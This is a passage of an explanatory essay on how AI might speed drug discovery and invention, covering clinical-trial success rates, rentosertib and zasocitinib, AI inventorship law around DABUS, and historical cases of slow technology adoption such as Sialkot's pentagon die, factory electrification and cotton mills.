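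The samples are very small. A true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74% could plausibly produce 4 successes in 10, so the Phase II result rules out little. The Phase I result is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on the comparison rate. Chance alone would produce 21 or more successes in 24 about 4% of the time if the true rate were the FDA's 70%, and almost never if it were a historical rate of 50%.

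Roland reports newer figures from IQVIA, a health data company. AI-enabled programs at small and young drug companies had a 75% success rate in Phase I over the latest three years, well above the rate for similar companies' programs without AI. In Phase II the two groups did about equally well, and too few programs had finished Phase III to compare. IQVIA counted a program as AI-enabled only if it could verify the use of AI, which makes the classification more reliable but the sample smaller.

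Haque and Sai-Palm's *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, a study for a 2026 cancer conference, counted 117 AI-enabled treatments in human trials. By December 2025, 60 of these had completed Phase I and only 8 had completed Phase II, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). A treatment can complete a phase without passing it. Any Phase II success rate for AI drugs is still based on a handful of cases, too few to be accurate to within a few percent.

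### Safe molecules, uncertain targets

A drug is meant to act on a target in the body, usually a protein. It can fail because the molecule is bad or because the target is the wrong one. Santoro (2026) argues that AI has largely solved the first problem but made very little progress on the second. Chemistry and physics determine whether a molecule holds together and sticks to its target, and there is a lot of data to learn from. Whether blocking the target changes the course of a disease depends on biology that researchers have only partly mapped.

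Phase I mostly tests the molecule, and Phase II is the first real test of the target. A sugar pill would pass Phase I.

*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes an explanation from Bender and colleagues that gives AI less credit. Most AI projects have worked on established biology with familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely whether or not AI designs the molecule. IQVIA's breakdown fits this explanation, since the largest share of the AI programs it counted designed a molecule for a known target. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing AI-designed drugs with conventional drugs for the same targets.

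But familiar targets ought to help in Phase II as well, because researchers already have some reason to think they matter. If AI companies picked easier targets and still got ordinary Phase II results, their record there is slightly worse than it looks. (A familiar target isn't always a proven one, so this may not amount to much.)

### Sixteen candidates for one medicine

The value of a higher success rate depends on which phase improves. The FDA's rates for the first two phases and the middle of its range for the third give a candidate entering Phase I a 0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275 = 6.4% chance of passing all three, so a company needs about 16 candidates for each success. The table shows what happens if AI raises Phase I success to 85%, or doubles Phase II success to 66%. It uses Santoro's average trial costs of $4 million for Phase I, $13 million for Phase II and $20 million for Phase III.

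| | Enter Phase I | Enter Phase II | Enter Phase III | Trial cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rates | 15.7 | 11.0 | 3.6 | $279 million |
| Phase I success at 85% | 13.0 | 11.0 | 3.6 | $268 million |
| Phase II success doubled | 7.9 | 5.5 | 3.6 | $176 million |

A higher Phase I success rate cuts the number of candidates needed from 16 to 13 but saves only 4% of the trial cost, because the company still has to put 11 drugs through Phase II to get one success. Doubling the Phase II success rate cuts the number of candidates to 8 and saves 37%. Phase III trials often cost far more than $20 million, which would make both savings a smaller share of the total.

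Santoro reports a more optimistic estimate from the Boston Consulting Group, whose researchers carried out the 2024 analysis. They estimate that AI would roughly double a drug's overall chance of reaching the market, from 5–10% to 9–18%. Most of the difference between the estimates comes from the Phase I pass rate they assume for ordinary drugs. An 85% pass rate with AI multiplies the chance of passing by 1.7 if half of ordinary drugs pass, but by only 1.2 if 70% do.

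### Rentosertib, from target to Phase III

Rentosertib is the best test so far of whether AI can find both a new drug target and a molecule to act on it. Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company, developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, even with existing drugs, according to PharmaVoice.

Insilico's software picked the protein TNIK as a target, and a second AI system generated molecules to block it. A lead investigator says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before, according to AIAIAI.FYI. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company went from the target to a candidate ready for formal safety studies in about 18 months. Santoro puts the usual time for this work at four to six years, so AI may have saved two and a half to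 four and a half years. Insilico then tested the drug on 78 healthy volunteers in a Phase I trial and found it acceptably safe.

The Phase IIa trial, a small first test in patients, enrolled 71 people in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes four equal groups, three on different doses and one on a placebo, who took their pills for 12 weeks alongside their usual medicines. The trial mainly checked safety. It also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, which falls as the lungs scar.

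Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9), according to IntuitionLabs, and fell by 20.3 mL on the placebo (−116.1 to 75.6), according to AJMC. The difference is about 119 mL in the drug's favor. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a range of about −10 to 250 mL, so the trial doesn't quite rule out no benefit.

Seven patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems, though four of them were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for the disease. Only 67% of the high-dose group finished treatment, compared with 88% of the placebo group. With about 18 people in a group, losing a few patients can noticeably shift the average.

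The researchers who ran the trial called for larger and longer trials. On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first Phase III patient had taken rentosertib. In this trial, 320 patients at 47 Chinese centers are due to take either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The main measure is how fast their lung capacity declines over the year, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026).

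The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for main results, 37 months after the first dose. Each patient's part takes only 12 months. Most of the other 25 months are presumably for finding 320 patients with an uncommon disease and analyzing the data. Roland names enrollment as a critical reason trials in general are getting longer. Enrollment time has little to do with how fast lungs scar, and adding hospitals or finding patients in better ways could shorten it.

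### Is zasocitinib an AI drug?

The FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed as of November 18, 2026, when AIAIAI.FYI last checked its list. The FDA's records don't show whether a company used AI, so whether a drug qualifies depends on the tracker's definition. Under a generous definition, zasocitinib could become the first approved, in March 2027.

In trials, about 70% of patients taking the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on a placebo. In a direct comparison, it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, while Sotyktu, an approved pill that acts on the same target, did so for 14%.

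It is unclear how much of this to credit to AI. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, assessed more than 13,000 compounds with a combination of physics-based simulation and machine learning. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) points out that the work began around 2016 with a physics-based method for calculating how tightly a molecule binds. Sotyktu's approval in 2022 had also already shown that blocking the drug's target works. Peter Tummino, Nimbus's head of research, said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". Graham Heap, who leads the program at Takeda, gave AI more credit, telling Dermatology Times that it greatly increases the number of compounds researchers can design and screen.

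Zasocitinib probably doesn't count as a machine-generated invention. If the FDA approves it, that will be good evidence for computer-aided chemistry but almost no evidence about whether AI can find new targets, and the Phase II failures come from the choice of target.

### Drugs that failed

BenevolentAI's software proposed the target for BEN-2293, an ointment for eczema. In a Phase IIa trial, 91 adults used either the ointment or a placebo for 28 days. The ointment met its safety goal but did not reduce itching or inflammation enough to meet either of its effectiveness goals. The company soon announced up to 180 layoffs.

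In a Phase II trial of Recursion's REC-994, a drug for clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain, the abnormal areas shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% on the placebo. Santoro writes that the benefit did not hold up, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. Rentosertib's 12-week result could fade in the same way.

Good molecular design doesn't guarantee safety either. Schrödinger, which designs drugs with physics-based software, stopped developing a cancer drug called SGR-2921 in August 2025 after the drug killed two patients in Phase I. The first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, DSP-1181 for obsessive-compulsive disorder, needed less than a year of early research but never got past Phase I. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that DSP-1181 had looked safe, and that companies often drop drugs for commercial as well as medical reasons.

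### A vaccine designed in two days

The COVID-19 vaccines show how much testing can speed up when governments and companies try hard enough. Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the virus on January 11, 2020. Two days later, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design. This was possible because researchers had already spent years studying related coronaviruses and messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions into cells.

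| Date in 2020 | Step for Moderna's vaccine | Days since the design |
|---|---|---|
| January 13 | Design settled | 0 |
| February 7 | First batch for human trials | 25 |
| March 16 | Phase I begins | 63 |
| May 29 | Phase II begins | 137 |
| July 27 | Phase III begins | 196 |
| November 30 | Main results; Moderna applies to the FDA | 322 |
| December 18 | FDA allows emergency use | 340 |

If an AI had designed the vaccine in two minutes, people would have got it about two days sooner. The human trials took 259 days, and the FDA's decision took 18 days.

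Moderna saved time mainly by running steps in parallel. It tested the vaccine on animals while Phase I was under way, and it started Phase III before Phase II had finished. The US government paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, so factories were producing it during the trials. FDA staff reviewed data as it arrived.

The trial still had to wait for volunteers to get sick. About 15,000 got Moderna's vaccine and another 15,000 a placebo, in two shots four weeks apart. By the main analysis, 196 had caught COVID-19, 185 of them in the placebo group. The trial produced a result quickly because infections were common that autumn. If they had been a tenth as common, Moderna would have needed about ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long.

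The FDA also wanted at least half of the participants followed for two months after their last shot, because serious side effects of vaccines usually appear within that time. It then allowed emergency use, which requires less evidence than full approval. Moderna's vaccine did not get full approval until January 2022.

So evidence delay can be shortened, but this costs money. Building a factory for an untested vaccine makes sense in a pandemic, when each month of delay means many thousands more deaths. A company with 16 ordinary candidates, 15 of which will fail, can't sensibly do it for all of them. AI could change this if it could identify the few worth the risk, but that again requires predicting whether a drug will work.

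### The case for speed and the case for caution

A patient diagnosed with pulmonary fibrosis today may well die before the results of rentosertib's trial are available. If the drug works, people will have died because of the delay. Economists such as Alex Tabarrok argue that regulators give these deaths too little weight, because everyone can identify the victims of a bad drug, while people who die waiting for a good one rarely know what would have saved them.

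Thalidomide is the best-known argument for taking time to review a medicine. The German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations in around 10,000 babies before the company withdrew it in Germany in November 1961. The FDA had received an application to sell it in the United States in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing the application, repeatedly asked for more data, so the drug never went on sale there. She was worried at first about nerve damage and didn't know of the danger to babies. Her delay protected Americans because the harm was discovered in other countries before the drug could be approved in the United States.

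Delay of that kind works partly by luck. A trial of encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, gives a better reason to wait for evidence. After a heart attack, people with many irregular beats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed these drugs to prevent deaths. The drugs did suppress the beats, but when researchers compared them with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died within about ten months, against 26 of 743 on the placebo. The doctors had a plausible theory and an improved measurement, which is about as much evidence as an AI-discovered drug has after an encouraging Phase IIa trial.

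If companies could sell every drug that passed Phase I, then at the illustrative success rates, patients would have 11 new drugs to choose from for every one that would have passed the later trials. They would also have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, so evidence about whether the drugs work would arrive more slowly or not at all.

None of this justifies leaving an application unread for months, or gaps between trials when nobody learns anything, since cutting these delays makes no drug riskier. It is harder to decide whether to let people use a medicine while the evidence is still incomplete, and rules can allow this in steps.

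*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, published by Becker's Hospital Review in October 2026, describes Utah's pilot of a Nolla Health AI system that can write new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that go on the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterward, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

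Such a rule lets supervision loosen as experience builds up, but 100 patients is not much experience. If none of them has a serious problem, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If none of 500 patients has one, the rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, whose side effects are mostly mild and easy to see. For a pill that can damage the liver, a state would want thousands of patients before it reduced the doctor's supervision.

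## Institutions that carry an invention into use

A regulator can allow a new product, but it can't make anyone pay to develop it or persuade anyone to use it. An invention can be legal everywhere and still go unused because nobody has enough money or reason to develop or adopt it. The money and reasons come from institutions, which here means the funders, firms, laws and routines that decide whether anybody develops an invention and adopts it. Patent law is included because it gives people a reason to develop inventions. A patent doesn't give its owner permission to sell anything, but it lets the owner stop others from copying the invention for about 20 years.

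### The valley of death

The *valley of death* is the stage at which a project is too applied for research grants and too risky for investors. Once a university group has shown that something works and published the result, the next step is a prototype, a safety study or a pilot plant, which costs far more than the research did and produces few papers.

The National Academies' *Transforming Research and Higher Education Institutions in the Next 75 Years* (2023) records a panel discussion of the difficulty of carrying discoveries into use. Mark Fishman, a Harvard biologist who used to work at the drug company Novartis, said that universities tend not to reward this work and that many journals don't regard toxicology as science. Drug companies can feel that scientists overrate their own discoveries. Geraldine Richmond, then an under secretary at the US Department of Energy, said that companies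 stay out when the risk is too high.

Staying out can be rational for a company. Suppose a pilot plant costs $20 million and has a one in five chance of working. If it works, the technology is worth $250 million to everyone, but the company keeps only $60 million, because customers get lower prices and rivals copy what they can. The plant is worth building for society, since its expected value is $50 million, but the company can expect only $12 million, which is less than the plant costs. The table shows what would change the company's decision.

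| | Company's cost | Chance of success | Company keeps if it works | Expected return | Worth building? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $20 million | 20% | $60 million | $12 million | No |
| The original idea was free | $20 million | 20% | $60 million | $12 million | No |
| Government pays half | $10 million | 20% | $60 million | $12 million | Yes |
| Better choice of projects | $20 million | 40% | $60 million | $24 million | Yes |
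| No patent | $20 million | 20% | $20 million | $4 million | No |

A free idea makes no difference, because by this stage somebody has already paid for the idea.

Xerography, the process behind the photocopier, went years without a backer. Chester Carlson made his first copy in New York in October 1938, and more than 20 companies turned him down over the next few years. In 1944 the Battelle Memorial Institute, a nonprofit research organization in Ohio, agreed to develop the process. At the end of 1946 Haloid, a small maker of photographic paper now called Xerox, bought a license for $10,000. Haloid spent about $75 million on xerography between 1947 and 1960, roughly twice what it earned from its ordinary business in those years. Its first really successful copier, the 914, came out in 1959.

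Carlson was offering a faint image and at least a decade of expensive work, so the companies that refused him were less foolish than they look today. They probably refused many other inventors too, and historians rarely write about the refusals that turned out to be right.

Richmond's department tries to lower the risk with loans and with demonstration projects that companies can learn from before they build their own plants. Fishman warned against taking the money from basic research, whose budget is small compared with the cost of development. Public money also needs competent management, as Babbage's quarrels with the Treasury showed. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, told the panel that the real shortage was of leaders, not money or ideas, because nobody systematically teaches scientists to manage a project or win backers. He may underrate the shortage of money because he had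 found backers himself.

### Who invented what a machine designed?

The last row of the table shows why it matters whether anyone can patent a machine-generated invention. Stephen Thaler, an American physicist and computer scientist, has tested the question around the world. He says his AI system, DABUS, independently invented a food container with a fractal surface and a flashing light for search and rescue. According to R&D World, he filed US applications in July 2019 that named DABUS as the sole inventor, and argued that naming himself would be a false statement.

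Almost every patent office and court asked to accept the AI system DABUS as an inventor has refused. South Africa granted a patent, but without examining the substance of the application. India's patent office refused in April 2026, though that decision isn't final, according to Intepat's *USPTO AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance vs India's DABUS Position* (2026).

The refusals rest mostly on what "inventor" means in patent law. The UK Supreme Court held in 2023 that "only a person can devise an invention," as quoted in Managing IP's *AI can't invent, UK Supreme Court rules*. The German Federal Court of Justice's *DABUS* (2024) explains the reasoning more fully. Being an inventor means more than finding the solution. It also brings rights, including the right to the patent and a personal right to recognition, and a machine can't hold rights. The judges therefore did not need to decide how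 clever DABUS was.

The harder question is which human can be the inventor instead, and countries differ on this.

In Germany, a person qualifies as an inventor by contributing something that significantly influenced the result, even if the contribution was not itself inventive. The Federal Court of Justice left open whether owning or building the AI is enough, or whether the person must do something closer to the invention, such as starting the search or choosing among its results. It let Thaler name himself as the inventor with a note that he had prompted the AI DABUS to generate the invention. It did not let him state in the description that an AI had created the invention, because that would make it unclear who the inventor was.

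Swiss law is similar. The Federal Administrative Court's *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025) explains that a person qualifies as the inventor by contributing substantially to the AI's processing of data, recognizing the result as a patentable invention and applying for the patent. The court told the Swiss patent office to resume its examination with Thaler as the inventor.

The United States has a stricter standard for inventorship. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and requires a human to have *conceived* the invention. That person must have had "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand", and a general goal or research plan isn't enough.

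Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and the system returns one complete structure that works. The chemist would have a good claim to be the inventor in Switzerland. The claim is less clear in the United States, because the chemist had only a goal until the answer arrived, and US guidance leaves unclear whether understanding a finished answer counts as conceiving it. *AI and Patentability*, advice to companies from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, takes the position that fully autonomous output gets no protection without human conception.

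The problem rarely surfaces during the patent application, because the USPTO generally presumes that the people named on the form are the real inventors. It is more likely to come up years later, when the product is selling and a competitor challenges the patent. A US appeals court reaffirmed in April 2026 that a patent naming the wrong inventors is invalid unless the owner can correct it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026). The owner cannot correct it if no human conceived the invention, because there is no inventor to name.

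So far companies have dealt with this by naming their scientists as the inventors. R&D World gives the example of halicin, a potential diabetes drug that MIT researchers identified as an antibiotic in 2020 by having a neural network search a library of existing compounds. It describes a lot of uncertainty among research companies, but no project dropped because of the rule. In Germany and Switzerland, then, the rule mostly affects who is named as the inventor. In the United States it could become an obstacle as AI systems do more of the work alone, above all for medicines, where the developer has to recover the cost of years of trials. But US regulators protect new drugs from generic copies for some years, whether or not the drugs are patented.

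### Recognizing a useful idea

Once an invention works and somebody is willing to sell it, other firms have to notice it and understand what it could do for them. Around 1990, the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the term *absorptive capacity* for a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially.

Cohen and Levinthal argued that a firm's absorptive capacity, its ability to recognize and use outside knowledge, depends mostly on what its people already know. Research therefore benefits a firm in two ways, by producing inventions and by keeping its staff able to follow inventions made elsewhere. If a firm closes its laboratory to save money, expecting to read published results for free, after a few years it may have nobody who can judge them. It may not notice the opportunities it misses, because the people who would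 have spotted them have left.

Other firms could read about the penicillin mold, but Pfizer had an advantage in producing the drug because it already knew how to grow a different mold in deep, aerated tanks.

A firm lacks absorptive capacity when nobody there sees the value of the instructions, even though they are complete. This is different from lacking tacit knowledge, which is what the instructions leave out, but firms often lack both.

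### A better way to cut pentagons

Sialkot, a city in Pakistan, makes about 30 million soccer balls a year. The usual ball has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels. Workers called cutters stamp the panels out of sheets of artificial leather, using a press and a shaped blade called a die. Cutting hexagons wastes about 8% of a sheet because they fit together without gaps, while cutting pentagons, which don't, wastes 20–24%.

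In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) describe how they found a better way to arrange pentagons on a sheet for cutting. They first paid a consultant $4,125 to find one, but he couldn't. Then one of them noticed a different pattern in a YouTube video of a Chinese factory, and he and an architect designed a die to match. The die cuts 272 pentagons from a standard sheet, up from about 250. The team learned only later that mathematicians had published the pattern in 1990 and that it was in Wikipedia's article on pentagons.

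The new die lowers a typical firm's total costs by about 1%, in an industry where profit margins average 8%. A typical firm that bought one would recover the expense in 43 days.

In May 2012 the team gave the die to 35 firms chosen at random. It gave another 18 firms the die's value in cash, $300, and gave 79 nothing. The team expected the 35 to start using the die quickly and planned to study how it spread to the others. After 15 months, only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with it. One of the city's largest firms, which had been given nothing, had bought 40 of the dies and had also made more than 1,000 balls with them.

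When the team asked the other firms why they hadn't adopted the new die, the most common answer was resistance from employees. More than 90% of the firms paid cutters by the piece. The die slowed cutters down, at least while they were learning to use it, so they earned less, and the owner kept all the savings on material. Some cutters told the owners that the die didn't work well. The large firm with 40 dies paid its cutters a monthly salary and a bonus.

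The owners could easily have afforded to compensate the cutters, whose wages are less than 1% of the cost of a ball. Even if cutting pentagons took twice as long, the extra wages would add only 0.15% to a typical firm's costs, while the savings in material would reduce them by 0.98%.

In September 2013 the team ran a second trial with the 31 firms from the first group that were still in business. Some owners got only a reminder about the die and an offer of another demonstration. The rest also got an explanation of the conflict over pay, and the team offered one cutter and one printer at each of their firms a bonus of about a month's earnings ($150 for the cutter and $120 for the printer) if they could show the owner that they had mastered the die. The piece rates did not change.

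| | Bonus offered | Reminder only |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15 | 16 |
| Not yet using the die | 13 | 13 |
| Accepted the bonus offer | 8 | – |
| Started using the die within six months | 5 | 0 |

If the offer had made no difference, all five new users would have been in the bonus group by chance only about 2% of the time. The bonuses seem to have worked, but the trial was small and can't separate the effect of the money from that of the explanation. Atkin and colleagues argue that the cost of getting started, which the payment could have covered, can't explain both the low adoption before the offer and the size of the increase after it.

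Still, eight of the 13 firms in the bonus group did not take up the die. Any owner could have paid the same $270, which a typical firm would have recovered in about three weeks. The owners may not have thought of it, or may have felt that changing how they paid people was more trouble than it was worth, but the experiment doesn't show which.

### Factories built around a steam engine

Electric motors required a different kind of factory building. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Electric motors accounted for less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery in about 1900, almost two decades after the Pearl Street power station opened, according to a 1990 article by the economist Paul David summarized in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

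At first, many factories adopted *group drive*, in which an electric motor ran several machines by turning a section of the old shafting. The rest of the factory changed little. With *unit drive*, each machine had its own motor, so factories could remove the shafts and belts. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter, single-story buildings, and rearrange one department without stopping the others. Devine (1983) concluded in *From Shafts to Wires* that electricity saved energy, but that the greater output from the same labor and equipment mattered more.

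The productivity gains from electrifying factories took decades to appear. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that for about thirty years, output in US manufacturing grew less than 1% a year faster than the labor and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929, the difference rose to more than 5% a year. In that decade, electricity's share of factory power grew from just over 50% to nearly 80%. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the acceleration didn't come from a few lucky inventions.

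Waiting to switch to electric power made sense for many factory owners. Suppose an old factory costs $100 a day to run, and a new electric one would cost $80 a day to run and another $30 a day to pay for. The owner saves $10 a day by keeping the old factory, even though it is the worse design. When it wears out and the owner has to pay for a new building anyway, the electric design is cheaper.

The new buildings were only part of the cause. David and Wright point out that power from regional utilities became much cheaper after about 1914, partly because state regulation replaced control by individual towns. Mass immigration from Europe also ended, and industrial wages relative to other prices were 50–70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to save labor and keep experienced workers. Industries that electrified more also got more output from their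 buildings and machines, which supports the factory-design explanation, but one decade of history isn't enough to determine how much each cause contributed.

### Are firms getting worse at using ideas?

US firms have roughly tripled their spending on research and development since 1977, while growth in sales per worker has stayed about the same. Many economists conclude that ideas are getting harder to find. Firms may instead be finding as many ideas as ever but doing less with them, which would suggest that institutions are a growing bottleneck.

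*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tested the two links separately by matching patents to Census Bureau records of US firms from 1977 to 2021. It found no general decline in either.

A firm that raised its research spending by 10% typically got about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more by 2016. Firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, by about 1.2 points in the late 1970s and 3.7 points in 2012–2017.

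The decline was in the growth that firms' own patents don't explain. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because it has become easier to keep rivals out, but they didn't measure this directly. If they are right, the weak point is the spread of knowledge between firms, which depends partly on absorptive capacity. Patents also leave out many ideas, including most of the small improvements that made power stations much more efficient.

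*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) examines manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. It reports that the returns to research have risen sharply, but also that research becomes obsolete sooner and that rivalry between firms has increased. Neither this study nor the previous one supports the claim that firms have lost the ability to turn their own ideas into growth.

### What cheaper ideas would change

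If ideas were easier to produce, more proposals would compete for funding in the valley of death. If investors can pay for ten pilot plants a year, raising the number of proposals from 100 to 1,000 lowers the share they can fund from 10% to 1%. The extra 900 proposals help only if someone can tell which are better. Drug companies already suspect academics of overrating their drug candidates, and they are likely to trust a long list from an AI system even less until the system has a record of successes. The fourth row of the first table suggests that a system that could reliably double the success rate of the chosen projects would help more than one that produced ten times as many proposals.

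Large numbers of machine-generated ideas could also weaken patents. To be patented, an invention has to be new and not obvious to a specialist who knows what is already public. If an AI system publishes millions of designs, a company that later wants to develop one of them may no longer be able to patent the design itself. The Federal Court of Justice did not decide if using AI to find a solution could affect whether it counts as inventive.

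AI could most easily help with absorptive capacity. Any factory owner who asked a language model trained on the 1990 mathematics paper could have learned of the better pentagon pattern, without a consultant or the chance discovery of a video. A small firm with no laboratory could use a model to learn which outside results matter to its business. The firm would still need someone who thought to ask and could tell a good answer from a bad one.

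AI would have helped less with the cutters. The 35 firms had the die, but most didn't use it because the cutters, who knew how well it worked, stood to lose by saying so. An owner could have checked the cutters' claims by using a camera and software to count the pentagons from each sheet, but would still have had to change their pay. The same conflict can arise when a company introduces AI and has to ask staff how well it works, if the AI would cut their hours.

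When a factory owner should replace a working building depends on how much better the new one is. In the example above, a new building that cost $80 a day to run was not worth having until the old one wore out. If AI helped engineers design one that cost $65 a day to run, the total would be $95 including the $30 for the building, and the owner would gain by replacing the old factory at once. Most owners would then want new buildings at the same time, which would require enough builders, motors and power lines for all of them.

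## Why a technology that works in one place fails in another

An all-electric factory is useless in a town with no power line. *Local conditions* are the climate, pests, power supply, wages, skills and suppliers that a design depends on. Its designers may never have thought to list these conditions because they were already present where the designers worked, so people often discover them only when they try the design elsewhere.

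Some technologies don't work in a new place. Vaccines will spoil in a refrigerator that needs constant power if the clinic's electricity fails every night. Others work but cost more than they save. Suppose a machine costs $20 a day and does the work of two people. Where wages are $15 a day, it saves $30 and the owner gains $10. Where wages are $3 a day, it saves $6 and the owner loses $14, even if it runs perfectly. Better insulation or a battery might save the vaccines, but the owner in the low-wage area needs a machine that costs less than $6 a day.

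### Cotton mills with the same machines

Around 1910, cotton mills in most of the world used very similar machines, because factories in Lancashire, England, supplied most of the equipment outside North America. They also sent out operating manuals, and often mechanics. Many managers were British too, including 27 of Bombay's 55 mill managers in 1895. Yet one New England worker did as much as 1.5 British, 2.3 German or nearly 6 Greek, Japanese, Indian or Chinese workers, according to Clark (1987), in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?*

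Clark, an economic historian, counted how many machines each worker tended. He converted spinning machines into an equivalent number of looms, based on how many workers each type of machine needed in Britain.

| | Weekly wage | Looms (or equivalent) per worker | Wages to run one English worker's machines | Cost of turning cotton into cloth (England = 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England | $8.80 | 2.97 | $6.04 | 1.25 |
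| England | $5.00 | 2.04 | $5.00 | 1.00 |
| Germany | $3.80 | 1.28 | $6.06 | 1.28 |
| Japan | $0.80 | 0.53 | $3.08 | 1.01 |
| India | $0.78 | 0.50 | $3.18 | 0.91 |
| China | $0.54 | 0.48 | $2.30 | 0.75 |

A Chinese worker earned 11% of the English wage, but a Chinese mill needed about four people to run the machines that one English worker ran, so its labor cost 46% as much. German wages were 24% below English wages, but German labor still cost 21% more. Germany's mills worked, but they would have had trouble covering their costs without a tariff to keep out British cloth. In 1911 Britain still accounted for 81% of the world's net exports of cotton yarn and cloth.

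Part of the gap comes from the equipment, since only North America used many automatic looms. When Clark corrected for the mix of machines, New England workers tended about 4.6 times as many as Chinese workers, down from 6.2 times. (The corrected figure leaves out helpers who didn't tend a machine, and poor countries seem to have had more of them.)

Clark argues that low wages alone don't explain why mills in poor countries employed so many workers. Even when labor is cheap, hiring extra people makes sense only if they save something else, for example by getting more out of each machine. But Chinese spindles produced less yarn than English ones, 0.515 ounces an hour compared with 0.651. Clark calculates that even if Chinese mills had got 15% *more* from each machine than English mills, this would have justified only about a seventh of their extra workers. Extra workers could also have let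 a mill use cheaper cotton, whose threads break more often, but mills in poor countries were just as overstaffed in jobs where breakages didn't matter, such as taking full spools off the machines.

Inexperience doesn't explain much either. Mills in the American South hired farm families who had never worked in a factory, and the industry there grew almost as fast as China's, but each worker tended over five times as many machines as a worker in China. Workers from countries with less efficient mills were also capable. More than a quarter of the workers in the northern US mills were Polish, Portuguese, Greek or Italian, yet mills in those countries needed three to six times as many people per machine as New England's did. Emigrants may have been unusually energetic, but Portuguese emigrants to Brazil worked in mills only a third as efficient as New England's.

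Clark concludes, after ruling out the alternatives, that "local culture" seems to have determined how much workers did. He admits that his sources can't show exactly what about each place mattered. The best clue is that workers often refused to take on more machines. In the 1920s a visitor to a Bombay mill watched two spinning frames for three minutes without seeing a thread break, yet the workers would tend only one side of a frame. They told him they were satisfied with their pay, and that taking more machines would be unfair to the many people looking for work.

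Their answer fits an economic explanation at least as well as a cultural one. Where jobs are scarce, a worker who takes over a neighbor's machines puts the neighbor out of work and may be the next to lose a job. Clark objects that workers everywhere fought over the number of looms, but the number in dispute matched local wages: one or two looms per weaver in India, four or six in Britain. He therefore doubts that bargaining inside the mills was the root cause. But wages also tend to be higher where a dismissed worker can easily find another job, so this pattern doesn't rule out bargaining as the root cause.

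### Seeds bred for other people's pests

A seed can fail in a new place even when farmers are willing to plant it. A maize variety that resists the insects and diseases of Iowa may have no defense against those of Kenya. According to Harvard University's *Who Benefits from Technological Progress*, economists have discussed such "inappropriate technology" since the 1960s but had trouble measuring which technologies suit which places.

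Moscona and Sastry's *Inappropriate Technology* measures the mismatch between countries with records of where crop pests and diseases live and which plants they attack. For each crop, it compares the pests in one country with those in the countries that lead in farm research. The fewer pests two countries share, the larger the mismatch. A maize variety bred in one country has a fair chance in another if the two have most of their maize pests in common. Using data on new plant varieties and harvests, the paper finds that mismatch reduces both the transfer of technology and production.

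Inventors pay far more attention to the pests of rich countries. Moscona (2023) reports an average of 57.2 patents worldwide for each pest or disease present in the United States and 11.1 for each one that isn't. Among those that live in only one country, the average is 42.1 patents if the country is the United States, 1.9 if it is India and 1.0 if it is Brazil. These averages are unadjusted, and some of the American pests may do more damage. Patent counts also miss varieties that public breeders release without patents. But these factors alone are unlikely to explain a ratio of more than 20 to 1 between the United States and India.

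Moscona and Sastry estimate that technology poorly suited to local conditions explains 15–20% of the gap in farm productivity between countries. If one country's farms produce $1,000 less per worker than another's, this mismatch would account for $150–200 of the difference on average. The estimate depends on an economic model as well as on data.

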